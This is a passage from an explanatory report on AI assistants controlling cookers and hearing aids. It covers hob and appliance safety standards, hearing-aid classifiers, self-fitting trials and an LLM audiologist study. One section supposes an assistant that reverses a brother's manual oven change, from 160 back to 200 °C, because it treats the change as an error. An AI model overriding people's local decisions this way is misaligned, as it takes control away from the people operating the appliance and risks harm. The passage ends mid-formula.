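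Clause SA3.8 requires a hob that is switched off remotely to confirm to the sender that it received the command and carried it out. If a message gets lost, the user should find out instead of believing that the hob is off. A separate clause, SA3.7, forbids cancelling a cooking mode remotely, perhaps because a cancelled program could leave the surface on at another setting.

A sensor can also cause overheating, especially if it is separate from the hob, such as a wireless probe. If the probe is lying on the worktop, it measures room temperature, so the hob keeps heating a pan that is already very hot. Testers reproduce this by misplacing the sensor and choosing the maximum temperature. The hob must detect that its heating has no effect on the reading and shut off within two minutes. The standard also sets stricter software requirements for the function that limits the temperature than for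 the one that holds the target, so that a fault in ordinary control is less likely to cause a fire.

These clauses would stop an assistant from starting the hob while its owner was on the bus. They apply only to induction hobs, so they would not stop the assistant from heating the oven underneath. They also do not change appliances already in people's homes. Intertek gave manufacturers until April 2025 to make their listed products comply, and many households will keep older cookers for years.

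### Local controls and lost connections

Annex U of the sixth edition of IEC 60335-1, the general international safety standard for household appliances, covers remote control. UL Solutions' *IEC 60335-1, Ed. 6, Annex U* explains that controls on the appliance must take priority over remote ones, and that safe operation must not depend on the connection. Communication software must be separate from the rest. The appliance must also identify the user or device at the other end, verify that identity and authorise it. The annex leaves privacy to other rules and exempts appliances that use the connection only for messages or monitoring.

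The rule about connections matters a great deal for an assistant that runs on a distant server. Suppose it starts a roast and is due to send the "off" command at 7:10, but the router fails at 7:05. Under Annex U the oven must remain safe without the command, but it could still burn the roast. A better assistant would send the finishing time with the first command, so that the oven could turn itself off on time.

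In August 2024, the IEC published the seventh edition of IEC 60335-2-6, its standard for fixed cookers, hobs and ovens (IEC, 2024). The new edition added requirements for operating ovens remotely and for systems that regulate induction hobs automatically or remotely. It builds on the sixth edition of the general standard, so Annex U applies to these appliances too. But manufacturers may still be using older editions in countries that have not adopted the new one. Another part of the series covers portable cooking appliances, which probably include countertop ovens like June's.

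The 2024 standard generally does not cover use by people who need supervision or instruction to use a cooker safely, or children playing with it. So a daughter who wants remote control to keep an eye on a father with dementia can't assume that a cooker meeting the standard is safe for him to use alone.

### When an AI agent sends the command

Limits built into a hob apply equally to an AI agent and to a person controlling it by phone. Even if an agent misreads a request, a hob that meets UL 858 should not let it skip the manual start, exceed 316 °C or heat a ring that somebody has turned off. These limits lie outside the language model, as does Google's block on unlocking doors.

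The rule on changing a running program is a weaker protection because it relies on a person's judgment. UL 858 allows remote changes "by the user". Someone who raises the target from 90 to 250 °C presumably knows what is in the pan, but an agent might do it because it has confused the two front rings, and the hob would still make the change. SA3.7 and SA3.8 do not settle whether a change chosen by an agent counts as a change by the user. A manufacturer could argue that the agent is just another remote control. That is reasonable if the cook told it to turn the stew down to 70 °C, but much less convincing if she asked it to "sort out dinner" and it picked the temperature itself.

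Annex U's requirement to identify "users and/or devices" may help, because an assistant could have its own identity, and an oven could then give it fewer permissions than the owner. But if the assistant logs in with the owner's account, the oven can't tell them apart. Even a separate login shows only where a command came from, not whether a person wanted it.

The lasting permission in UL 858 is also a poor fit for agents. A woman might enable remote operation in March so that she can watch a stew from her phone, then connect an assistant to the same account in September. The hob would accept the assistant's commands although she never agreed to that at the appliance. The confirmation that the hob has switched off goes to the "remote source", which would now be the assistant. If the confirmation never arrives, the assistant has to tell her, or the rule won't stop her from believing the hob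 is off.

An assistant could also undermine the priority of local controls by later reversing a change made at the appliance. Suppose the brother turns the oven down from 200 to 160 °C because the top of the pie is browning. A minute later the assistant notices that the temperature differs from its plan, takes this for an error and sets the oven back to 200 °C. The brother's change took effect at once, as Annex U requires, but lasted only a minute. To respect the purpose of the rule, the assistant should treat a change made at the appliance as a new instruction and follow it until someone says otherwise.

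One possible rule would let agents turn the heat off but require a person's agreement before they turn it up. This is consistent with requiring an assistant to be nearly certain before it heats an oven unasked. Turning the heat down is harder to classify because it reduces the risk of fire but can let dangerous bacteria grow, for example in chicken that sits for hours at 40 °C. The agent would need to know what is cooking and how long it has been there, which a temperature sensor can't detect.

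The manual start also disadvantages people with little use of their hands. They might gain the most from a voice-controlled hob, but they cannot start one that meets UL 858 without another person. Letting an assistant start it would give them more independence, but something would have to replace the glance a person gives the hob before turning it on. A camera could check for tea towels, for example, but the manufacturer would have to show that it misses them no more often than people do.

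## How a hearing aid decides what its wearer hears

A hearing aid's software changes the sound many times a second while the wearer is listening, so she cannot check each change beforehand, as she could look at a hob before switching it on.

### From the microphones to the ear

Many hearing aids that sit behind the ear have two microphones. *Hearing aids*, a medical review, explains that the device can use the delay between them to tell where a sound comes from. If the microphones are 12 mm apart, a voice from behind reaches the rear one about 35 millionths of a second before the front one. When the processor delays the rear signal by the same amount and subtracts it from the front signal, the two copies of the voice cancel. A voice from in front reaches the front microphone first, so the added delay moves its two copies further apart and much of it survives, though the processor has to boost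 the low frequencies afterwards.

This is the basis of *directional focus*. The cancellation is only partial in a real room, where echoes of a sound behind the wearer also arrive from other directions. *Assistive Hearing Technology for Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Spoken Language Learners* puts the improvement in signal-to-noise ratio at 2–3 dB. That ratio is the difference in level between the sound a person wants and everything else, and an improvement of 3 dB about doubles the wanted sound's power relative to the rest.

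An *environment classifier* labels the surrounding sound, for example as speech in noise, and selects the processing. *Inside the AI Engines Powering 2026's Premium Hearing Aids* (Hamilton, 2026) reports that the classifier in Phonak's new EON aids analyses the scene 700 times a second. According to HearingTracker, a review site, this classifier controls when directional focus, noise reduction and the separation of speech from noise turn on. A wrong label can therefore affect several other stages at once.

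Older noise reduction uses acoustic properties to sort sound into speech and noise, then turns down what it classifies as noise. This generally makes listening more comfortable but doesn't help people recognise more words, according to *Do Adolescent Hearing Aid Users Prefer Digital Noise Reduction to Be Activated?* (Picou, Branscome and colleagues, 2026). Newer aids use a deep neural network trained on speech mixed with other sounds to estimate which part of the mixture is speech.

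The aid then amplifies each band of frequencies by a different amount. Hearing loss is often worst at high frequencies, so the aid might add 10 dB at 500 Hz and 30 dB at 3,000 Hz. It also amplifies loud sounds less than soft ones. Finally, a limiter stops the output from exceeding a set maximum, for example when somebody drops a tray of plates.

Starkey's 2025 hearing aid made more than 80 million automatic adjustments an hour, according to Dave Fabry, the company's chief hearing health officer (Lake, 2026, *Billion-dollar tech company Starkey unveils its newest hearing aid*). That is more than 22,000 a second. Even if most of them are tiny changes to one frequency band, nobody could approve them one by one.

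The wearer can still agree to slower choices, such as which program to use or how strong the noise reduction should be. This is like setting a heating schedule, as the woman on the bus did in October, except that she knew what 20 °C would feel like and can't predict how a classifier will label a restaurant. Switching on an automatic mode is therefore delegation, even though the result feels like a machine doing its job.

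### Guessing whom she wants to hear

Phonak's classifier tracks "your most likely listening intent", according to Christine Jones of Sonova, Phonak's parent company, whom Hamilton interviewed. A hearing aid has to guess at this intent. Its microphones can measure how loud a sound is and where it comes from, and its software can estimate whether the sound is speech, but neither can determine from the sound alone whether the wearer is interested in it.

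The direction the wearer faces is a useful clue, but people don't always look at what they are listening to. An adult may be looking at her plate, for example. Children between one and six, with or without hearing loss, look at the person talking only about 40% of the time, according to research cited in *Assistive Hearing Technology for Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Spoken Language Learners*.

Suppose the woman is at a restaurant with her brother, who sits in front of her. Behind her, a man is talking more loudly than her brother, and a smoke alarm goes off in the kitchen. The table gives the levels in decibels before amplification, assuming that directional focus lowers all sound from behind by 6 dB and noise reduction lowers all sound except speech by 10 dB.

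| | Brother | Man behind | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reaching the aid | 65 | 70 | 60 |
| Noise reduction only | 65 | 70 | 50 |
| Directional focus only | 65 | 64 | 54 |
| Both | 65 | 64 | 44 |

With noise reduction alone, the man stays 5 dB louder than her brother, because the network correctly classifies both of them as speech. Adding directional focus brings him down to just below her brother. But the two together also lower the alarm from 5 dB below her brother's voice to 21 dB below it. Amplification may still make the alarm audible, especially since smoke alarms are usually high-pitched and she gets the most gain at high frequencies. But she is less likely to notice it than if the aid had left the relative levels unchanged.

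Now suppose the man behind her is telling a story about someone she knows, and she would rather listen to him. The microphones pick up the same sound as before, so a more accurate classifier would not help. To hear him better, she would have to turn round, which would reveal that she was listening, or change the setting on her phone.

The alarm is an easier problem in one respect, because almost everyone wants to hear a smoke alarm, so a manufacturer can make that choice in advance for all its customers. *Design and Integration of Alert Signal Detector and Separator* proposes a detector for hearing aids that would pick out sirens and alarms, which people with hearing loss find extremely hard to perceive in noise when the source is out of sight. A warning has to reach people who are facing away from it, so turning towards the sound doesn't solve the problem.

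Under Horvitz's rule, such a detector should be very easy to trigger. If missing an alarm is a thousand times as bad as hearing a false one, the aid should let a sound through whenever the probability that it is an alarm exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. That would also let through the beeps of microwaves, kitchen timers and reversing lorries. A wearer who heard all of those at full volume might switch the detector off, so the best threshold is probably somewhat higher than this calculation gives.

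### Five designs from 2026

All six major hearing aid brands launched new AI platforms in 2026, according to Hamilton. Some of the makers openly disagree about how much of the surrounding sound the wearer should hear.

In GN Hearing's *New ReSound Sensia™ hearing aids lift the voice you want to hear* (2026), division president Peter Justesen says most neural-network noise reduction ignores what the listener wants and so favors the loudest voice (the second row of the restaurant table). Sensia combines a neural network with a classifier and a four-microphone directional system, and the wearer selects a talker by facing them. Laurel Christensen, GN's chief audiology officer, says it turns on the right features "while not making the decision of what to hear for the listener".

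This is a fair description of how the wearer chooses between two talkers, but it fits the rest of the scene less well, because the classifier still determines when directional focus comes on, and the focus then favours whatever is in front. Christensen also counts it as an advantage that results no longer depend on the patient remembering to change programs. It may well be, but it means the software now makes a choice the patient used to make.

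Oticon (2026) criticises the industry for a "one-sided, speech-only AI approach" that it says goes against how the brain makes sense of sound. Its Reveal aids run two systems at once, all day. Speech AI enhances the voices of people around the wearer, while Context AI preserves and balances other sounds. Susanna Løve, Oticon's head of commercial audiology, told Hamilton that sound once treated as noise can be useful context, and that the aim is to balance it with speech. In the restaurant, this should suppress the alarm less, provided Context AI treats it as context. The software also has to set how much clatter to let through, and the right amount depends on whether she is trying to follow her brother or just enjoying the place.

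Signia (2026) describes four networks in its MaX platform that share information. They detect speech, detect the wearer's own voice, analyse the scene and process noise. Signia says the system adapts continuously to several features of the scene, instead of choosing from a fixed list of programs, and adjusts noise reduction according to whether the wearer is in conversation. The wearer's own voice is a sensible clue, because people who are talking usually want to hear the replies, but it would help less at a lecture, where the wearer may not speak.

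Phonak's EON page describes an automatic system that selects programs through the day, including one for speech in loud noise. Hamilton reports that the network behind that program picks up voices from all around, so the wearer doesn't need to face the person talking. This suits a group at a round table, but it gives up the clue GN relies on, which is the direction the wearer faces. Phonak has also changed when the system leaves the loud-noise program, so that it stays on longer when noise levels go up and down. That should prevent distracting switches in the middle of a conversation, but it presumably also keeps other sounds suppressed for longer once the room has gone quiet.

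Starkey (2026) announced Omega AI+ on 1 October, with a new processor and four networks. According to Lake, each network handles a different part of the sound, and a new compressor switches between making speech clearer and keeping sound natural. Edge Mode, an AI setting that users previously had to turn on, can now stay on all the time. Fabry said many patients want this to happen "at a subconscious level", with no more engagement with the device than necessary. People who find apps tiring will probably welcome the change. But in terms of the five roles, they go from requesting help when they need it to being observers of whatever the aid does.

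The makers back these designs with impressive figures, most of which come from their own tests or marketing.

| Product | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ReSound Sensia | Classification and feature use 88% more accurate than the closest premium rival | A 2026 paper by Groth and Cui that GN Hearing cites |
| Oticon Reveal | 60% stronger brain response | A 2026 study that Oticon cites |
| Signia MaX | 97% of wearers do better in noisy group conversation than with key competitors | Signia's own white paper |
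| Phonak EON | Up to 10 dB better signal-to-noise ratio | A 2024 study by Phonak, before EON |

Phonak also claims that EON beat four other hearing aids, but the title of the study it cites mentions only "three key competitors". Starkey's previous model, Omega AI, achieved up to 8 dB and 28% better speech intelligibility than earlier models in laboratory tests, according to Hearing Health & Technology Matters' *Starkey’s New Omega AI Hearing Aid Platform Emphasizes Smarter Sound*.

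The claims of "up to" 8 and 10 dB are hard to compare with the 2–3 dB from ordinary directional microphones, because they describe the best case and the result depends heavily on where the testers put the loudspeakers. HearingTracker, which carries advertisements for Phonak, has published a hands-on review of the EON Sphere with results from HearAdvisor, a testing laboratory. A test of all five products in one room, by people with no stake in any of them, would be more informative than five separate claims to be the best. The test should include an alarm, because a device could score very well on every measure in the table and still make alarms harder to notice.

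### Do wearers miss voices and warnings?

The evidence on how directional microphones affect speech from behind is mixed. Gazibegovic, Bohnert and Laessig (2024), in *Hearing Aid apps*, summarise four earlier studies of children. In one, an adaptive directional microphone made speech from behind slightly harder to understand, but the gain for speech from in front was larger. Another found that directional focus and noise reduction together had no effect on understanding in either direction. A third found that the microphone helped some children and hindered others, and that speech from behind took more effort and was harder to follow. The fourth found a benefit wherever the talker was.

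According to the review *Head movement and its relation to hearing*, directional microphones help in complicated surroundings only if listeners point their head within 30° of the person talking. When the next talker is far off to one side, adults using these microphones take longer to turn and make more searching movements, so in a group they could miss the start of each reply. Age may also matter, as the systematic review *Factors in the Effective Use of Hearing Aids* cites a study in which directional microphones helped people in their seventies less than people in their fifties.

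These experiments mostly tested speech, and their results may not hold for alarms and traffic. An alarm is loud and repetitive, so it may stay audible through processing that would hide a quiet remark, but a bicycle bell or an electric car may not. Researchers could test this by having the same people do an absorbing task with the features on and then off, and measuring how many warnings they notice and how quickly. The sounds would have to be unexpected, because people who are waiting for an alarm will hear it sooner.

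### What adolescents chose

Picou and colleagues tested whether people who like noise reduction in a laboratory also use it in ordinary life. Their team, which included Sonova, fitted 18 young people with Phonak Lumity aids, a model several generations older than EON. They excluded two who had not worn the aids at home and one who had missed a visit, and analysed the results of the other 15, who were aged 10 to 17.

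Each participant sat facing a loudspeaker that played sentences, while four others played restaurant noise at the same level. They heard the same two sentences with the noise reduction at two different strengths and chose the one that was easier to listen to. Neither they nor the experimenter knew which setting was which. After 18 comparisons, 12 of the 15 participants (80%) preferred the noise reduction on, seven of them at full strength. But it made little difference to how well they understood speech, as the signal-to-noise ratio at which they could repeat half the sentences hardly changed between off, weak and strong.

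They then took the aids home for a week, with an app that had a slider for the noise reduction. The researchers asked them to adjust the slider in noisy places and save the setting. On the researchers' scale, the noise reduction came on above 57%. The average setting was 71.3% in the laboratory before the trial and 77.5% afterwards. In the field it was 60.1%, which was not significantly different from having the noise reduction off.

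Part of that gap may be accidental. Four participants had no saved field setting, because of technical trouble or because they had not followed the instructions, and all four had preferred noise reduction in the laboratory. Use of the slider also varied widely, from once or twice in the week to many times a day. The gap may also exist because the laboratory noise contained no intelligible speech, so participants had nothing behind them that they might want to hear. In a real restaurant, they may want to hear a friend sitting to one side.

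Picou and colleagues recommend turning the noise reduction on by default and giving patients the app in case they prefer something else. That seems reasonable, because the feature made listening easier without making speech from in front harder to recognize. But the study doesn't establish whether it makes sounds from other directions harder to recognize. Measurements in a test box showed that the feature lowered noise from behind by more than the directional microphones did on their own.

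An automatic setting can also be worse than the one a person would pick. Gazibegovic and colleagues had 16 children and teenagers use an app to adjust the noise reduction and directional focus for themselves in cafeteria noise. With their own settings, they understood half the sentences in noise 2.1 dB louder, relative to the speech, than with Phonak's automatic program. They knew which setting they were using, which may have improved their results. But some found the app laborious or worried that people would think they were playing with their phone, and one complaint was that the aid "should know what I want to hear without my intervention".

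### An assistant that explains sounds

A phone can describe sounds on its screen for people who can't hear a warning however much a device amplifies it. In *UbiHearo*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) present an Android app that tells deaf and hard-of-hearing users which sounds matter and what to do about them. They first surveyed 100 such people aged 15 to 60. 71% said they missed sounds more than once a day outdoors, and the same share said they did at home. Most wanted more than a label such as "car horn", since a horn matters far more to someone crossing a road than to someone on a sofa.

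The app listens in short bursts, four times every ten seconds, to save the battery. If it detects a sound worth examining, it records for longer and checks the phone's sensors. Footsteps suggest the user is moving, while Wi-Fi networks and satellite signals help show whether they are indoors. One small language model turns these readings into a description of the situation. A second combines the description with the sound and writes short advice, such as to slow down and check the surrounding vehicles.

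When fixed checks on frequency and timing confirm an alarm or siren, the app alerts the user directly, without using either model. If the checks are inconclusive, it sends a cautious notification. As with Google's block on unlocking doors, an error by the language model can't cancel the protection. Hearing aids could similarly exempt confirmed alarms from noise reduction.

Car horns do not get this treatment, so the user has to wait for the models. The delay on a Pixel 8 phone was as short as 1.2 seconds for someone walking outdoors. A car at 50 km/h travels about 17 metres in that time. The advice also depends on judgements about what people can safely ignore. One example in the survey treats shouting in a playground as something to ignore, although it might be a warning about a ball heading for the user's face.

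Five people used UbiHearo for 21 days. It responded to sounds 33,880 times, or about 320 times per person per day, and users marked about 8% of the responses as wrong for the situation. Satisfaction ranged from 88.7% to 99.4%, but Wu and colleagues counted every unmarked response as appropriate, so these figures may include wrong responses that users didn't bother to mark.

The button also can't record a sound that the app missed. If the app fails to pick up a siren, a deaf user gets no response to dislike. In a separate test on recordings with speech, alarms and brief sounds, the app's listening schedule caught 95.7% of events. Listening five times in ten seconds instead of four raised that to 97.1%, but the researchers kept the sparser schedule because the gain was small and the extra listening used more power. They also had 100 other people judge four sample responses each. These people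 judged that the app had understood the situation correctly in 89.5% of cases and given usable advice in 87.3%.

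## Who should change a hearing aid's settings

A hearing aid's automatic features work within settings that someone chooses in advance, such as how much the aid amplifies each frequency band (its gain) and the loudest sound it can produce. Traditionally, a clinician chooses these settings. She measures the quietest tones a patient can hear at several frequencies to produce an audiogram, then uses a standard formula to turn it into a target gain for each band. She checks that the aid reaches those targets with a thin microphone in the ear canal.

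The formula gives only a starting point, because people with the same audiogram like different amounts of sound. *The Collaboration between Hearing Aid Users and Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Sound* (Balling, Mølgaard and colleagues, 2021) cites research on 189 adults whose preferred gain varied by about 15 dB, even with the most extreme cases excluded. Many wearers will therefore want their settings changed. A wearer can now change them herself with an app, or a learning algorithm can change them based on her choices. A general AI assistant, like the one that planned dinner for the woman on the bus, could in principle do it too.

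### What each party has to go on

| | Has | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | The audiogram, a look inside the ear, the measured output in the ear canal | The sound of the restaurant where the trouble arose |
| Wearer | What she wants to hear, and whether a sound hurts | Any sign of the sounds she is missing |
| Learning algorithm | The noise level and settings at that moment, and other wearers' choices | Her purpose, unless it asks |
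| General assistant | Her calendar, messages and past requests | The audiogram and the sound in her ear, unless the maker gives it access |

The clinician has the best measurements but has to rely on the patient's memory of the problem. Høydal, Fischer and colleagues (2020), who include employees of the hearing aid maker Signia, point out that nobody can remember exactly how something sounded days or weeks ago. For example, a patient may only vaguely describe the trouble they had at a noisy dinner, and the clinician has to try to fix it in a quiet office.

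Only the wearer knows what she is trying to do. Balling and colleagues give the example of someone sitting on a park bench near a playground, who may want to shut out the noise and work, relax while staying aware of her surroundings, or listen for a particular child. An assistant that had read her calendar might guess she was there with her nephew, but asking her would be more reliable.

### Can wearers set up their own aids?

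Self-fitting means the wearer sets the amplification without a clinician, usually through an app. In some products she turns the sound up or down until she likes it, while in others the app gives her a hearing test first. *Subjective benefits from wearing self-fitting over-the-counter hearing aids in the real world* describes one product with a test, made by Eargo. The aids play tones at various levels while she wears them, and the app finds the quietest ones she can hear and uses them to set the amplification. She can then adjust the volume, bass and treble.

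*Validation of a Self-Fitting Method for Over-the-Counter Hearing Aids* (Sabin, Van Tasell and colleagues, 2020) tested the first approach on 75 people, mostly new users with mild to moderate hearing loss. An audiologist fitted everyone's hearing aids and fine-tuned the settings. For the next month, 37 people kept those settings, with a slider that could turn the volume up or down by 8 dB. The other 38 started again from no amplification, using an app with two wheels. One wheel raised the amplification in a pattern that suits typical hearing losses, and the other shifted the balance between bass and treble.

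On average, the self-fitters chose an overall gain within 1.8 dB of the audiologist's, though the gap was 5.6 dB in individual frequency bands. They reported better sound quality than the other group, and slightly preferred their own settings in blind comparisons. The two groups did equally well on standard measures of benefit and at understanding speech in noise. These results are encouraging, but the self-fitters had already used professionally chosen settings, so they knew what good ones sounded like. Bose, which made the prototype, also employed three of the four researchers.

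*Comparing self-fitting strategies for over-the-counter hearing aids* (Knoetze, Manchaiah and colleagues, JAMA Otolaryngology, 2024) compared the two approaches to self-fitting. Twenty-eight people with mild to moderate hearing difficulties spent four weeks with an aid they adjusted by hand and four weeks with one that set itself from an in-app hearing test. The two approaches gave similar overall benefit (Cohen's d = 0.2, a small difference, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 0.6) and similar understanding of speech in noise.

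Participants were more satisfied with the aid they had adjusted by hand and wore it for longer each day. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 the largest possible difference, the effects were 0.4 for satisfaction and 0.3 for daily use. However, the confidence interval for daily use reached zero, and both measures came from a longer questionnaire whose overall score showed no difference. The maker of both aids helped fund the trial. People may value an aid more when they help set it, but a trial of 28 people is too small to establish that.

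There is more evidence comparing self-fitting with professional fitting, but it is inconsistent. *Self-Fitting Versus Professional-Fitting Hearing Aids* (Albazee, Alismail and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven randomised trials with 1,092 participants. The benefit wearers reported differed by an average of 0.01 standard deviations, which is practically no difference. But the confidence interval ran from −0.44 to 0.46, so either method could be moderately better, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

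The other results depend heavily on one trial. In *Effectiveness of an Over-the-Counter Self-fitting Hearing Aid* (2023), De Sousa and colleagues gave one group an aid in its retail packaging and had audiologists fit the same model for another group. When Albazee and colleagues left this trial out, satisfaction and daily use were both higher with professional fitting (by 0.65 and 0.40 standard deviations).

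The largest trial supports self-fitting. Humes and colleagues gave 584 adults the same hearing aids, fitted either by an audiologist or by one of two self-fitting methods. *Over-the-counter hearing aids and integrated health-monitoring sensors* (2026) reports that both self-fitting methods were "noninferior" to audiologist fitting after six weeks and six months, meaning that any disadvantage was smaller than a limit the researchers had set beforehand. However, a 2025 trial by Wu, Stangl and colleagues found signs of better real-world results when audiologists fitted the aids, though over-the-counter aids also did fairly well, according to HearingTracker.

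Even if professional fitting is somewhat better, many people would not get it. Knoetze and colleagues estimate that under 20% of American adults with hearing loss use hearing aids, partly because of the cost. Without self-fitted aids, people who can't afford a clinician may go without hearing aids altogether.

Self-fitters may also have problems that nobody notices. Albazee and colleagues found no significant difference in how many people needed follow-up adjustments, but they warn that a low number can mean either that the aid works well or that the wearer doesn't recognise a problem or know whom to ask.

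### What wearers say about control

Larsson and Karlsson (2024) interviewed ten experienced wearers aged 53 to 90 for *Swedish translation and content evaluation of the Empowerment Audiology Questionnaire (EmpAQ—15)*. Each read the questionnaire aloud and explained their answers, including their response to the statement "I feel in control of my hearing device(s) and accessories".

Most of them discussed control in practical terms. One woman was pleased that her app could send sound straight to her aids, and said she knew what to do when it failed. One man couldn't change the volume through the app during phone calls, and felt he had less control as a result. Others wanted to adjust more of the settings themselves. That would presumably help a man who was reluctant to contact his clinic because it was so busy.

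Some interviewees doubted that they could ever be in control, whatever the device did. One man had felt less in control as his hearing worsened and he came to depend on his aids. An app with more sliders might not help him much. The interviews were meant to test the wording of a translation, so they don't show how common these views are, and Larsson works for the hearing aid company WS Audiology. But the interviews suggest that people judge control by whether they can get the sound they need when they need it, which a study of average gain wouldn't measure.

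### When wearers drift away from the recommended program

Croucamp, Frisby and colleagues (2025), in *Preset Hearing Aid Program Selection in Low-Income Communities*, followed 36 people in South Africa, aged 76 on average, who chose among four ready-made hearing aid programs. Community health workers helped them try each program in conversation and told them they could switch at any time. The workers recorded which program was on at the fitting and at visits over the next six months. Two audiologists later used each person's audiogram to pick the best program for them, without telling the participants or the health workers.

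| Program | Audiologists' choice | In use at fitting | In use at six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| General purpose | 0 of 36 | 8 of 35 | 6 of 29 |
| For high-frequency loss | 21 | 12 | 8 |
| For low-frequency loss | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| More gain at all frequencies | 15 | 6 | 4 |

By six months, the most common choice was the program for low-frequency loss, which the audiologists had not picked for anyone. The researchers report that 80.6% of participants (29 of 36) changed program at least once, but they seem to have counted people with missing visits as having changed. Among the 26 with complete records, 19 (73%) changed.

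The drift away from the audiologists' choices is also uncertain. Croucamp and colleagues report that agreement in the left ear fell from 42% to 28%, but the change was not statistically significant. Both percentages are out of all 36 people, although only 29 had a program recorded at the last visit. Among those 29, agreement at that visit was 34%.

Some of these changes may have been accidental, since the switch for changing programs was on the aid, where a person could easily press it while putting the aid in. Nobody logged the changes between visits or recorded the reasons for them, so deliberate and accidental changes look the same in the data.

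Comfort is another likely explanation. High-pitched sounds can seem harsh to someone who hasn't heard them for years, and Croucamp and colleagues cite evidence that many new users prefer slightly less amplification than the formula recommends, even when more would make speech clearer. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches for the Personalization of Amplification* (Tasnim, Ni and colleagues, 2024) describes another experiment, in which 20 people compared a manufacturer's usual setting with one that had less gain around 1,000 Hz. They liked the two equally overall, but preferred the usual setting for understanding speech and the reduced one for comfort. They also chose the reduced one in cafeteria noise.

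A man who spends most of the day alone with the radio may reasonably choose a hearing aid program for comfort, even if that program would serve him badly at a medical appointment. His choice is a legitimate preference only if he knows what he is giving up. A clinician could check by having him compare the program with the alternative several times without knowing which is which, and by testing how many words he understands with each. If he can't pick the same program consistently, he probably has no real preference. If he understands fewer words with his favourite and didn't know it, the clinician should tell him, then let him keep it if he still prefers it.

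Croucamp and colleagues did not measure how well participants understood speech, so their data can't show which explanation fits most people. When a wearer's chosen settings don't match her audiogram, it makes sense to ask her about them, but software shouldn't change them back on that basis.

### Algorithms that learn from choices

In preference learning, a system adjusts its future choices based on the user's past choices or corrections. In hearing aids, the results so far are mixed. Keidser and Alamudi (2013) had 18 people train aids that learned separate gains for six kinds of surroundings, such as quiet, music and car noise. Afterwards, eight preferred the trained settings, two preferred the original ones and eight had no preference. Aldaz and colleagues (2016) had similar results with a phone that learned when to turn on directional microphones and noise reduction. Of 15 people, seven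 preferred the trained settings, one preferred the untrained setting and seven had no preference.

About half the participants therefore noticed no benefit, though few ended up worse off. One reason may be that people's preferences are unstable. Walravens (2019), in *Trainable Hearing Aids in Practice*, had 52 adults choose between settings in simulated everyday surroundings. Their choices were more consistent when the settings differed a lot in loudness or in the balance of bass and treble, and less consistent in complex surroundings. This is a problem for preference learning, because wearers most want help in places like noisy restaurants, where their choices are least reliable. In a later trial with 23 people, those whose aids learned new settings did no better than those whose aids didn't.

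Widex's SoundSense Learn tries to get more out of each choice. The wearer says what she is doing and what she wants to hear, then compares two settings, A and B, and indicates how much she prefers one. The software estimates which combination of bass, middle and treble she would like best, and uses that estimate to pick the next pair. Each of the three controls has 13 steps, which gives

13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 settings

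and more than 2.4 million possible pairs. According to Balling and colleagues, who work for Widex and its parent company, the software needs at most 24 comparisons. She can save the result as a personal program or use it only where she is.

In an early test, eight of ten people reached a setting that they preferred in blind comparisons. The software never settled on a setting for the other two, apparently because their preferences were not systematic. Further laboratory studies found better sound quality but no significant improvement in the clarity of speech. An algorithm can maximise only what users are asked to judge, and the setting they prefer may not be the one that best helps them follow a conversation.

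With the Signia Assistant, which Høydal and colleagues describe, the wearer opens an app when something sounds wrong and chooses a description of the problem, such as loud sounds being too loud. The app reads the noise level and current settings from the aids. A neural network then picks the change most likely to help, based on her characteristics, her earlier preferences and what worked for other wearers, and applies it at once. After listening, she can keep the change, reject it or ask for an improvement. Her answer also influences which solutions the software offers other wearers.

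With this loop, the wearer can judge a change by hearing it. She doesn't need to know what a compression ratio is, and she can compare the new sound with the old one while the problem is still there. But the Assistant changes the aid's universal program, which she uses most of the time, so a change she approves over a noisy lunch can also affect how she hears a quiet voice that evening. The software also sometimes tries a less obvious solution to test whether it works better, and the wearer should know when it does.

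Fifteen experienced users tried the Assistant for 10 to 14 days and used it an average of 18 times each. Their final gains averaged 1–2 dB below the formula's targets, though some people had turned the sound up. Eighty per cent said they heard better with it, but tests of speech in quiet and in noise showed no significant change. Høydal and colleagues suggest that standard tests miss improvements in the situations that matter to each person. That may be true, but the participants also knew they were using a new feature, and the study had no comparison group.

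### What language models have been shown to do

A general assistant would need to interpret a complaint and decide whether a setting could fix it and whether the wearer should see a clinician. The best evidence that a language model can do some of this comes from Li, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*. They gave GPT-5 19 written rules, drawn from its practice on 73 teaching cases, and tools for reading audiograms and looking up references. The system and 17 practising audiologists then consulted with the same patients, simulated by another AI system, in 58 new cases in Chinese or English.

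Four other audiologists rated the transcripts without being told which were the AI system's. On a five-point scale, the system averaged 4.30 and the human audiologists 2.96, and the system scored higher in every case. Its lead was particularly large for responding to emotions, sharing decisions and giving the patient a written plan. Both raters judged the decision about whether the patient needed to see someone else inappropriate in 17 of the human consultations but only one of the system's.

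The comparison favours the machine in several ways. Li and colleagues developed the system's rules using the same 21-item scoring sheet as the raters, so it was tuned to this test. The human audiologists couldn't look into an ear, and a language model can write a long, considerate plan in seconds, which a busy clinician can't. More basically, the patients were simulated and nobody wore a hearing aid. The two lead researchers belong to a company, Orka Labs.

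The result is still relevant to delegation, because good advice about when to see a clinician would be valuable even from a system that never changes settings. Other work in 2026 has used language models to turn descriptions of sound into equalizer settings, which is closer to adjusting a hearing aid. Neither kind of research has tested an agent operating a device that someone is wearing, and an agent that gives excellent answers could still make operating mistakes, such as adjusting the aid in the wrong ear.

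### Too loud, too soft, or not a settings problem

The American rule for over-the-counter hearing aids, 21 CFR 800.30, limits their maximum output to 111 dB SPL (decibels of sound pressure), or 117 dB SPL if the aid uses compression that amplifies loud sounds less. The Bose prototype, which had compression, could reach 115 dB. A limit built into the device applies regardless of what an app or an assistant requests, as does the temperature cap on an induction hob.

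The legal limit prevents only the most dangerous output, and many people find much quieter sounds painful. Balling and colleagues cite measurements from 710 ears. For hearing losses up to 80 dB, discomfort began anywhere from below 70 to above 130 dB SPL. A wearer with sensitive ears therefore needs a personal limit far below the legal one.

Sound below the ceiling can also do harm if it goes on for long enough. The American institute for occupational safety, NIOSH, recommends that workers spend no more than eight hours a day at 85 dB, and halves the time for every 3 dB above that. For a level of L decibels, the allowed time in hours is

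T = 8 / 2^((L − 85)/3)

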